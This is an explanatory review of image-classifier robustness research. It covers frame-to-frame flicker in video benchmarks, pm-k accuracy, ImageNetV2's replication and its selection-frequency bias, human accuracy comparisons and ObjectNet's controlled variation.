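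Neighbouring frames also differ by much more than the changes attackers normally make. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured 10,000 pairs of frames a fifteenth of a second apart. The mean $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change in any pixel value, was 213 on a scale where 255 is the difference between black and white. Attacks typically stay within 16, and only 1.6% of the pairs were that close. If a dark edge moves by one pixel across a bright background, a few pixels change almost completely, although the picture looks the same to a person.

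Suppose a test set has 10 anchors with 20 neighbours each, and a classifier does as follows:

| Number of anchors | Answer on the anchor | Correct neighbours per anchor | Correct on every frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Right | 19 of 20 | No |
| 2 | Wrong | 0 of 20 | No |

The classifier is right on 8 of 10 anchors, so anchor accuracy is 80%. It is right on $5\times20 + 3\times19 = 157$ of the 200 neighbours, so mean neighbour accuracy is 78.5%. But only five correctly classified anchors have no errors among their neighbours, so pm-10 accuracy is 50%. The 30-point drop from anchor accuracy comes from just three of the 200 neighbours, one misclassified frame near each of the other three correctly classified anchors.

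The size of the window also affects the score. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right on 98% of frames would get ten in a row right about 82% of the time and twenty in a row about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). Real errors tend to cluster, so accuracy falls much less than this as the window grows. One network tested on YTBB-Robust was right on 91.4% of anchors. With independent errors, its pm-10 accuracy would have been about 17%, but it was 82.0%.

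### A milder measure of the same thing

Gu and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier is right on a neighbouring frame $x'$, given that it was right on the anchor $x$:

$$R(f) = \Pr\,[f(x')=y \mid f(x)=y].$$

In the example above, eight anchors are correct, and so are 157 of their 160 neighbours, so $R$ is 98.1%, a loss of about 2 points instead of 30. If the three misclassified neighbours all surrounded the same anchor, $R$ would not change, but seven of the ten anchors would be correct along with all their neighbours, and pm-10 accuracy would rise from 50% to 70%. Shankar and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to explain why the two measures can disagree so much. The measures also differ in that Gu and colleagues scored each distance from the anchor separately, while pm-k combines all the frames up to a given distance.

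Gu and colleagues tested 12 network designs, each trained in two ways, on the five frames on either side of the anchor. At 15 frames a second, this also spans about 0.3 seconds each way. Shankar and colleagues read the results as showing that the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy over that interval, even without human review of the frames. Gu and colleagues had first trained or fine-tuned every network on Youtube-BB frames. Without this step, ordinary ImageNet models had lost an average of 27% on the Youtube-BB task, mostly because the two collections differ, which is unrelated to flicker.

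Comparing average accuracy on anchors with average accuracy on neighbours does not measure consistency. Gu and colleagues note that neighbouring frames come from the same distribution as the anchors and are equally hard, so the expected difference is zero. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general relation in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. If $h$ is the share of images for which a right answer turns wrong and $r$ is the share for which a wrong answer turns right, accuracy falls by $h-r$. If both are 5%, average accuracy is unchanged, even though the classifier has switched between right and wrong on 10% of the images.

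Both video measures count $h$ and ignore $r$, so any classifier whose errors vary from frame to frame will show a loss. The pm-k drop would be zero only if every error covered a whole group of frames. The drop is therefore more useful for comparing models than on its own.

To see how much it matters that each model has its own worst frames, Shankar and colleagues tested every model on the same neighbour of each anchor, the one that the most models got wrong. The drops were smaller but still substantial.

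### Results for classifiers

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the anchors, accuracy on the worst frame within ten frames of each anchor, and the drop in percentage points. The percentage in brackets is the second figure divided by the first, which is the share of correctly classified anchors for which the model also classifies every other frame in the group correctly.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
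|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5 → 52.5, drop 15.0 (78%) | 57.0 → 43.8, drop 13.2 (77%) |
| ResNet-50 trained with JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 → 53.2, drop 15.6 (77%) | 62.3 → 45.7, drop 16.6 (73%) |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7, drop 15.1 (81%) | 91.4 → 82.0, drop 9.4 (90%) |
| ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 → 70.2, drop 14.6 (83%) | 92.9 → 84.7, drop 8.2 (91%) |
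| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the worst nearby frame | 36.2 → 29.8, drop 6.4 (82%) | Not reported |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 95.3 → 89.2, drop 6.1 (94%) | 95.2 → 88.5, drop 6.7 (93%) |

In their abstract, Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. In the preprint's full list of models, however, the medians are 17.0 points over 45 models and about 15 points over 60 models, respectively. Shankar and colleagues also describe 15.0 and 13.2 as medians for models trained on ImageNet, but those are the drops for a single network, the ResNet-50 in the first row.

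Models that are more accurate on the anchor frames are also more accurate on the worst frames, and the relation is nearly linear, but even the more accurate models lose accuracy between the two. The drop occurs in most classes. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the median drop per class was 14.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 6.7 on YTBB-Robust, although lions and monkeys were especially hard.

Training on degraded images did not help. The researchers tested seven such versions of ResNet-50 on each set, each trained with one kind of degradation, such as noise, blur or JPEG compression. The drops ranged from 15.0 to 18.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 14.5 to 19.3 on YTBB-Robust, so none was smaller than the drop of the plain network in the first row. A network trained against adversarial perturbations dropped 13.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, from a much lower starting accuracy.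 (Both versions of the paper print 12.4 in the main table, but the accuracies beside it are 54.3% and 40.8%, and the preprint's appendix has 13.5.)

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data, in this case frames from the two video collections. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it raised accuracy on the anchors by 13 points but left the drop almost unchanged, at 15.1 points compared with 15.0 before. On YTBB-Robust, the drop fell from 13.2 points to 9.4. The bracketed shares show slightly more benefit from fine-tuning, since the share of correct anchors that survived rose from 78% to 81% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 77% to 90% on YTBB-Robust. The drop can stay the same even when a network improves modestly, because a network with more correct anchors has more that can fail.

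The reverse happened when Shankar and colleagues trained directly for the worst case. For each training frame, they found the frame within $k$ that gave the highest loss and trained on that one:

$$\hat{L}(f(x_t),y_t) = \max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{N}_k(x_t)} L(f(\hat{x}),y_t).$$

The drop in accuracy from the anchors to the worst frames shrank from 15.1 points to 6.4, which they call promising, but anchor accuracy fell to 36.2%. They report that accuracy fell by 31.3 points on the anchors and 22.7 on the worst frames, but those figures are relative to the network that had never seen video. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline they use for the drop, accuracy fell by 44.6 and 35.9 points. The share of correctly classified anchors that stayed correct on the worst frames barely changed, from 81% to 82%, so the drop shrank mostly because the classifier had fewer correct answers to lose.

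OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions from the web. The model has by far the highest accuracy on the anchors and also the best survival rate, so its smaller drop is a real improvement. It still failed on at least one lookalike frame for roughly one in fifteen of the anchors it got right.

### Results for detectors

A detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It is higher when the detector finds more of the objects, gives them the right class and reports fewer objects that aren't there. A box counts only if it overlaps the true one enough. To adapt pm-k to this score, Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor with the neighbour on which the detector's average precision was lowest, then computed mAP on those frames. They used only ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because Youtube-BB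 has boxes for just one frame a second.

| Detector | Detection: anchors → worst frames | Boxes only: anchors → worst frames |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 62.8 → 48.8, drop 14.0 | 76.6 → 64.2, drop 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 63.1 → 50.6, drop 12.5 | 77.8 → 66.3, drop 11.5 |
| R-FCN with ResNet-101 | 79.4 → 63.7, drop 15.7 | 80.9 → 70.3, drop 10.6 |

The right-hand column scores the boxes and ignores the class names. Shankar and colleagues write that this did not improve the drop, and conclude that small changes between frames disturb the boxes as well as the labels. The second part is right, since 10 to 12 points remain with the names out of the picture. The drop did shrink for all three detectors, though, and for R-FCN by a third. (R-FCN ran on an older subset of the videos, so its scores are not directly comparable with the other two.)

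When the researchers used the first detector as a classifier, by taking the class of its most confident box, its drop was about 12 points instead of 15. That difference is within the margin of error for a set of 1,109 anchors, so it isn't clear evidence that learning to draw boxes around objects also makes a network classify them more consistently, though that is conceivable.

### Whether the drops are artefacts

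Before review, the fine-tuned ResNet-152 dropped 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10.0 on YTBB-Robust. After the annotators removed bad labels and dissimilar frames, it dropped 14.6 and 8.2. (The table comparing these drops lists 14.4 and 8.9, which again do not match its own rows.) Removing them therefore accounts for less than two points of the drop on each set. Errors became more common with distance from the anchor both before and after review. Review removed most of them at the far end of the window, where real changes are most likely.

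Some label errors surely remain, but most kinds would not create a drop in accuracy. If every frame in a group has the same wrong label, a steady classifier is wrong on both the anchor and its neighbours. A missing label, however, can create a drop. Suppose a frame shows a dog and a cat but is labelled only "dog". A classifier that answers "dog" in one frame and "cat" in the next is right both times, yet it would fail the group. This is why the corrections to 41% of the YTBB anchors matter. After them, an answer counted as correct if it named any of the listed classes.

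Matching ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 30 broad ones might also cause the drop in accuracy. To check, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with only the 30 classes. Its accuracy fell from 61.0% to 44.9%, or 16.1 points (15.1 in the preprint). After fine-tuning on video, the drop was 17.9 points.

Compression is harder to rule out. Video files store some frames in full and others partly as differences from their neighbours, so one frame in a group may be of lower quality than the rest, and pm-k would pick it out. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 gave these results with each type of frame removed:

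| Frames included | Drop in points | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.6 | 1,109 |
| Without frames stored in full ("i-frames") | 14.4 | 1,104 |
| Without frames built from earlier ones ("p-frames") | 10.2 | 415 |
| Without frames built from earlier and later ones ("b-frames") | 12.2 | 699 |

Shankar and colleagues consider these differences modest and conclude that compression is not a significant cause, but the test doesn't quite support that conclusion. Removing the p-frames cut the drop by 4.4 points, nearly a third. But it also left fewer frames in each group, which reduces a worst-frame drop whatever the frames' quality, and with 415 anchors the margin of error is about four points either way. A fairer comparison would have removed the same number of frames at random. JPEG training didn't help, which is some further evidence against compression as a cause, but JPEG and video compression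 damage images differently.

Frame rate seems to have little effect on the drop, which was 14.0 points for videos at 25 frames a second, 12.8 at 29 and 16.6 at 30.

### Why a small movement changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss offer a partial explanation. They tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, moved each picture by a single pixel and counted how often the top predicted label changed. When they cropped a square from the picture and moved the crop, the label changed for about 5% to 14% of pictures, depending on the network. When they shrank the picture and moved it on a black background, the label changed for close to 30%. The second setup is unlike anything in the training data, so the lower range is the better guide to normal use. The shifts are synthetic, but unlike an attack, they are not chosen to cause errors.

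A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of an image, so its response would simply shift with the image if the network did not also discard positions to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's ear is exactly in the centre of its view, and the next layer keeps every second position. The ear then registers only if it falls on an even pixel. The reduction multiplies across such layers. In InceptionResNetV2, the network that got the otter wrong, the combined factor is 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ shifts.

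The sampling theorem implies that discarding positions does no harm if the response varies smoothly enough across the image. Blurring the response beforehand therefore helps, but Azulay and Weiss found this only a partial remedy. Developers also train on randomly placed crops, which teaches a network to ignore position, but mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. Gu and colleagues found that more accurate networks were steadier under small shifts when the test pictures resembled the training set.

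An object moving across a video passes over odd and even pixels in turn, so this mechanism probably contributes to flicker. It can't be the only cause, because frames also differ in pose, lighting and blur.

### Whether one bad frame matters

A program can correct isolated errors by taking a majority vote over the last few frames, so the usual objection to pm-k is that one wrong frame in twenty matters little. If a classifier errs on 10% of frames independently, a majority vote over five frames is wrong less than 1% of the time. But errors cluster, and a vote can't fix an error that lasts for five frames. Voting also delays the response to a real change. At 15 frames a second, a new label needs three frames to win, which takes a fifth of a second. Shankar and colleagues argue that this kind of smoothing works well for recorded video and much less well for live video. They cite the official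 investigation of a collision between an automated test vehicle and a pedestrian, in which flickering classifications reportedly played a part.

Recent work on live systems suggests that the effect of a single-frame error depends on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's output. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detector for small devices, explains how one missed frame can turn into several. A tracking program may delete an object that the detector misses once, then require several new detections before reporting it to the rest of the system again. *Albireo* addresses this by retaining objects recently detected with high confidence for up to two missed frames. Windows of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because boxes stayed on screen after the object had moved on.

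In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) classified each traffic sign by a vote among its last five classifications. Once a label has enough votes and confidence, the program keeps it until strong evidence accumulates against it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 points over classifying each frame separately and took 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame, so much of the damage from flicker can be undone with little computation. They also found that three existing systems scored 20 to 30 mAP points lower on live video than on still pictures. Consistency shift alone does not account for this drop, since many of the signs in the video are distant, dark or blurred.

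In these applications, how long a run of errors lasts matters more than whether one occurs. A pm-10 score is the same whether one frame in twenty is wrong or all twenty are, so it is a better measure for a system that acts on every frame than for one that votes across frames. Reporting accuracy at several values of $k$, along with the lengths of the runs, would be useful for both kinds of system.

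### Recent tests of consistency

Models are still evaluated mostly on single images. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a popular family of detectors, notes that most benchmarks for these detectors use individual images, although many applications run on video.

Researchers have, however, run similar tests on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, a synthetic change about as slight as those between video frames. On average, a shift changed 4% to 8% of the answers, depending on the model, but for 11% to 24% of pictures at least one shift changed the answer. For the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 8% and 19%. Across 27 different alterations, including rotations and distracting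 text, the five open models changed their answer at least once for 23% to 52% of pictures.

The two kinds of figure differ in the same way as Gu and colleagues' measure and pm-k. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 6% of the shifts. If the eight shifts per picture were independent, that would affect 39% of pictures, but only 17% were affected, so the changes cluster, as the errors did earlier. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted any changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their numbers don't measure losses of accuracy. But they found that models were far more likely to be right about the pictures on which their answers never changed.

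The same model appeared steady in another test. *Before It Fades* (2026) asked it questions about videos and varied which frames it received by small random amounts. Its accuracy was 73.39% with evenly spaced frames and 73.50% and 73.52% with the two random selections. By the relation that Wei and colleagues give, these similar scores show only that about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Hundreds of answers could have changed in each direction without affecting the average.

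Other recent measures score agreement between frames but not correctness. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines stability as the negative of the expected difference between consecutive predictions, and measures accuracy separately. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing score that resembles pm-k. Among pixels whose true class stays the same for $t$ frames, it counts how many also keep the same predicted class throughout. A model that labelled every pixel "road" in every frame would get a perfect score on either measure, so neither can replace pm-k. An advantage of agreement is that it can be measured without labels. *PTC-IoU* (2026) uses it to estimate a detector's quality during operation, partly from how much of the detector's confidence carries over from one frame to the next. An object that the detector misclassifies in every frame would not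 lower that part of the estimate.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examined what happens inside vision-language models when a picture is altered slightly, and reports that a model may be somewhat unstable even when its answer stays the same. *What's the Catch?* (2026) uses "temporal consistency" in a different sense, testing whether such models notice that two consecutive frames have been swapped. The models mostly performed near chance, though they reliably spotted a frame of pure noise. A model could fail to perceive the order of frames in this way without flickering at all.

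Human review is the part of the original design that later work most often omits. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) looked for camera angles at which the internal features of nine widely used vision models, including CLIP, become unstable. In one example, two such angles hide the structure of a painting. A person could not recognise the painting from those angles either, and only someone who looks at the images can separate such cases from real flicker.

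## Testing on a separately collected dataset

Frames from one video show the same dog in the same garden, so researchers need new photographs to test whether a classifier recognises other dogs in other gardens. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and results on it show how much a score depends on incidental details of how the images were collected. ObjectNet was collected with a deliberately different procedure. This can expose a particular weakness, such as a reliance on familiar backgrounds, but other features of the images usually change too, which makes the cause of a lower score harder to identify.

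### Making two test sets comparable

The classifier should face the same task on both sets. Suppose it is right on 76% of all ImageNet test images, but on only 65% of those in 113 classes of household objects. If it scores 40% on new photographs of these objects, the drop is 25 points, not 36. This is why Taori and colleagues restricted $S_1$ to the classes in $S_2$. A tester also has to decide how to score answers from ImageNet's other 887 classes. The tester can count them as wrong or, more leniently, ignore those classes and take the highest-scoring of the 113. Either is reasonable if the tester applies it to both sets.

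Wrong labels can also create a drop in measured accuracy. If 5% of the labels in $S_2$ are wrong and all those in $S_1$ are correct, a perfect classifier scores five percentage points lower on $S_2$. Checking the new labels by hand prevents this, but it can make them more accurate than the old ones, which would hide part of a real drop.

Copies of training images have the opposite effect, because a classifier has usually memorised the answer. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, has about 800 near-duplicates of training images among its 10,000 test images, and Recht and colleagues found that most classifiers get 99% to 100% of them right. For a classifier with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy $a$ on the other images follows from

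$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1,$$

so $a$ is about 92.4%. The copies inflate the score by only 0.6 points, while classifiers of this quality lost 8 or 9 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set.

A program can find identical files by comparing their bytes, but near-copies are harder to find. For ImageNetV2, the researchers looked up each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours by three measures: distance between pixel values, distance between a neural network's internal features, and a standard index of structural similarity. They then inspected the closest pairs themselves. They also removed near-copies within the new set, since the 2012 Olympics had produced many almost identical pictures of gymnasts on the horizontal bar.

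Even datasets from different research groups can share pictures. In November 2026, *Benefit of Structured Representations* reported testing networks trained on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, against a second collection called Tsinghua Dogs. Before testing, the researchers removed 501 byte-for-byte duplicates. That number is large compared with the training set of about 3,300 images, though some of the duplicates may have matched images in other parts of Oxford Pets. The true number of shared pictures could be higher, because comparing bytes misses copies that have been cropped, resized or saved again.

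Finally, a drop needs a margin of error. ResNet-152 is right on 78.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images and 67.0% of ImageNetV2's 10,000. The 95% margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.783\times 0.217}{50{,}000}+\frac{0.670\times 0.330}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.010,$$

so the drop is 11.3 points, give or take one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set.

### How researchers built ImageNetV2

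Nearly all the images in ImageNet's standard test set came from Flickr, so Recht and colleagues collected the new ones there too. (The training images came from several search engines.) They searched for the names and synonyms of each class, at first only among pictures from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet's makers last released competition data. They chose this later period because ImageNet might already have used up the good pictures from the original one, although searching the original period would have avoided any change over time. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet and favour pictures that such models recognise.

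This produced 208,145 candidates, many of them blurry or unrelated to the class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid also included some original ImageNet images so that the same workers rated old and new pictures, because ImageNet's makers had not published their thresholds for accepting a picture and nobody could reassemble the original workers from 2010 to 2012.

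Selection frequencies differed greatly between classes. Pictures of African elephants usually scored between 0.8 and 1, but many workers confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. The researchers therefore matched each class separately, sorting its original images into five bins by selection frequency and drawing ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

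Over 33 rounds, they then looked through the whole set themselves and replaced unsuitable pictures. At one point about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, more than in ImageNet, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. These revisions raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points, so the review made the set easier and can't explain the drop.

The researchers also built two easier versions from the same candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other took the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

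| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the usual ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

All three versions have correct labels and come from the same website and period, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points among them. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and a few networks designed to match it. An accuracy of 75% therefore means little unless we know how strictly the images were filtered.

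The table also shows that the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than any of the three new versions. If selection frequency reliably indicated difficulty, accuracy should have risen on all three, but it fell on two.

### The size of the drop and the ranking of models

Every model lost accuracy on the matched version, including Fisher vectors, a method that predates the success of neural networks on ImageNet.

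| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on ImageNet to 90% on ImageNetV2, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, so someone who used ImageNet to choose between two models would almost always have chosen the one that was also better on ImageNetV2.

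One model's lead over another can also persist across other pairs of datasets. *Benefit of Structured Representations* compares an ordinary network with one designed to account for 90-degree rotations of the image. When trained from scratch on Oxford Pets, the rotation-aware network led by 15.22 points on the Oxford Pets validation images and by 15.26 points on Tsinghua Dogs. When trained on the much larger ImageNet, the ordinary network led by 4.45 points on ImageNetV2. The researchers conclude that the special design mainly makes up for a shortage of training data.

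Recht and colleagues split the change in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first part is the adaptivity gap, which arises if developers have tuned their models to the particular images in $S$. The second is the difference between the two distributions. The third is random sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point.

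Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. If years of tuning on the same 50,000 images had produced an adaptivity gap, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had more chances to tune. The researchers also re-split ImageNet's data and trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different group of former training images. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on every held-out group and 92.5% on the original test set, but 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The original test images therefore don't seem unusually easy compared with the rest of ImageNet. Neither result rules out tuning that inflated every model's score equally, but both suggest that most of the drop comes from differences between the original and new images.

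Such a difference can be very hard to find. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the old CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had just 3,200 images to train on, so a better detector may be possible. Although these networks could barely tell the two sets apart, classifiers were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

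### Whether noisy votes made ImageNetV2 too hard

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching of selection frequencies was biased. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. The estimate is unbiased for any one picture, but using it to match pictures from two different pools introduces a bias.

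A simplified example shows how. Suppose there are only two types of picture: clear ones, which 90% of all workers would tick, and doubtful ones, which 60% would tick. ImageNet's makers have already filtered their images, so 80% are clear. In the unfiltered Flickr pool, only 30% are. Ten workers judge every picture, and the researchers match pictures that got exactly eight ticks. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of getting eight, and a doubtful one has a 12.1% chance. By Bayes' rule:

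| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear pictures before voting | 80% | 30% |
| Share of clear pictures among those with eight ticks | 86% | 41% |
| Average true selection frequency of those with eight ticks | 86% | 72% |

The two groups have identical scores, but the new pictures are actually 14 points less likely to get a tick from a worker. Many of them were doubtful pictures that happened to get generous workers. This is regression to the mean, as with the unlucky districts in the health campaign. Rechecking the same ten votes cannot reveal the problem, because a doubtful picture with generous workers can get the same score as a clear one. Detecting it requires new votes.

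More votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues show this with a model in which true selection frequencies $s$ follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which has more high values, in ImageNet. With $n$ votes per picture, matching produces a mixture of the two:

$$p_{\mathrm{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}(s).$$

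If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, a set built with ten votes is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With forty votes, it is 91% like ImageNet.

To test the explanation on the real images, the researchers collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, probably because the researchers paid better and accepted only workers with good records. But ImageNet's figure also went from lower than ImageNetV2's to higher, even though the workers could not tell which dataset a picture came from.

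The original votes also suggest that noise is responsible for the drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. They also matched pictures on five votes, checked the result against the remaining votes, and found that the first five overstated the true selection frequency by two to three points. When they used the remaining votes to remove poor candidates before matching, models did better on the new set, even though its selection frequency on the five matching votes was the same as before.

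They went on to estimate how much of the drop the bias explains. Let $g(s)$ be a classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true selection frequency $s$. Its accuracy on a version of ImageNetV2 with ImageNet's mix of selection frequencies would be

$$\int_0^1 g(s)\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(s)\,ds.$$

Nobody can observe $s$ exactly, so the answer depends on how one handles the remaining noise.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
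|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Treat the 40-vote frequencies as exact | 5.7 points |
| Estimate the remaining bias by leaving out votes one at a time (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop. That figure relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the simplest correction halves the drop. The unexplained part might shrink further. Some workers select more pictures than others, which adds noise that the model does not account for. Also, two groups of workers approved ImageNet's pictures, years apart and perhaps with different standards, while only one group approved ImageNetV2's.

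The classifiers' errors remain after the correction, though. The less frequently selected pictures still have correct labels, and a good classifier should recognise them. Engstrom and colleagues describe the difference in selection frequency as another distribution shift to study.

### How people do on ImageNetV2

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five trained people to find out whether ImageNetV2 is harder for people too. If it is, models' lower accuracy on it is little evidence of weaknesses specific to models.

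They started by correcting the scoring, because many ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a coffee mug. Three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 images and marked each one right or wrong. About 18% of the ImageNet images had several right answers. "Multi-label accuracy" counts any of them as correct.

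Five people practised on other ImageNet images, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in shuffled order. They could consult a written guide and 100 training images per class, and they took a median of 26 seconds per image.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
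| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

The researchers calculated the drops before rounding. The models in the study lost 5 to 8 points on this measure, compared with 11 or more on top-1 accuracy, so ambiguous labels may account for part of the original drop. The people lost less than one point each. FixRes lost over six times as much as Person D, although they did about equally well on ImageNet, so being near the maximum score doesn't fully explain the people's smaller drops.

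The gap was widest for inanimate objects. On the 590 object classes, Person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%. People had more trouble with animals. Nine of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong showed dogs, and the other showed a monkey.

All five people were authors of the study, and three had reviewed the same pictures earlier. Those three waited six months before the test but might still have remembered some answers. The other two, D and E, had never seen the pictures and did just as well. The sample is also small. For someone who is right 96% of the time, the margin of error for the difference between the two sets is about 1.7 points, so people's accuracy could also drop slightly, but a drop as large as FixRes's is unlikely. Recht and colleagues had found something similar in a small test on CIFAR-10, where nine graduate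 students scored 0.8 points higher on the hardest new images than on the hardest old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues found that people select ImageNetV2 pictures less often, while Shankar and colleagues found that people label them just as accurately. Both findings can be true because selecting and labeling are different tasks. A worker scanning 48 pictures for a few cents may pass over an unusual chair that a trained person would easily name after half a minute. Most likely, ImageNetV2 has more pictures that look untypical at a glance, which lower the accuracy of models but not of careful people.

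If so, the corrected drop of 3.6 points does not mean that classifiers are nearly robust. The correction shows that most of the loss comes with less clear-cut pictures rather than with new pictures as such. The human results show that someone can do equally well on both sets. This would be possible even if the two distributions were quite different, so it doesn't establish that ImageNetV2 faithfully reproduces ImageNet.

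Recht and colleagues suggest better safeguarding future benchmarks by collecting extra test images at the start and keeping them hidden for several years. A drop in accuracy on those images couldn't come from a change in the workers or the website, so it would be much stronger evidence that developers had tuned their models to the public test set.

### ObjectNet and deliberate variation

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, without trying to reproduce ImageNet. This randomization is a control in the scientific sense, because it stops a classifier from exploiting accidental associations, such as the one between frying pans and stoves.

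Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of objects from their own appearance. For the other 30% it guesses from the background, and in ordinary photographs 60% of those guesses are right. Its accuracy is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 88\%.$$

If the background is random, it contains no information about the object. A guess among 113 equally common classes is then right less than 1% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 70%. The classifier recognises the objects themselves as well as before, but it can no longer use the background as a clue.

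*ObjectNet* reports a drop of 40–45% relative to performance on other benchmarks, far more than on ImageNetV2. Yet Barbu and colleagues point out that the pictures are easier than ImageNet's in one respect, because most of the objects are centred and unobstructed. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) says people generally have no trouble with the pictures, apart from a few confusing cases. That is weaker evidence than the five-person study of ImageNetV2, which measured human accuracy on both that set and ImageNet.

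ObjectNet deliberately has no training set, because training and test sets drawn from one collection can share patterns that large models learn and people don't notice. Researchers therefore have to test models trained on other data, usually ImageNet. With ImageNet models, they can use only the 113 classes the two datasets have in common.

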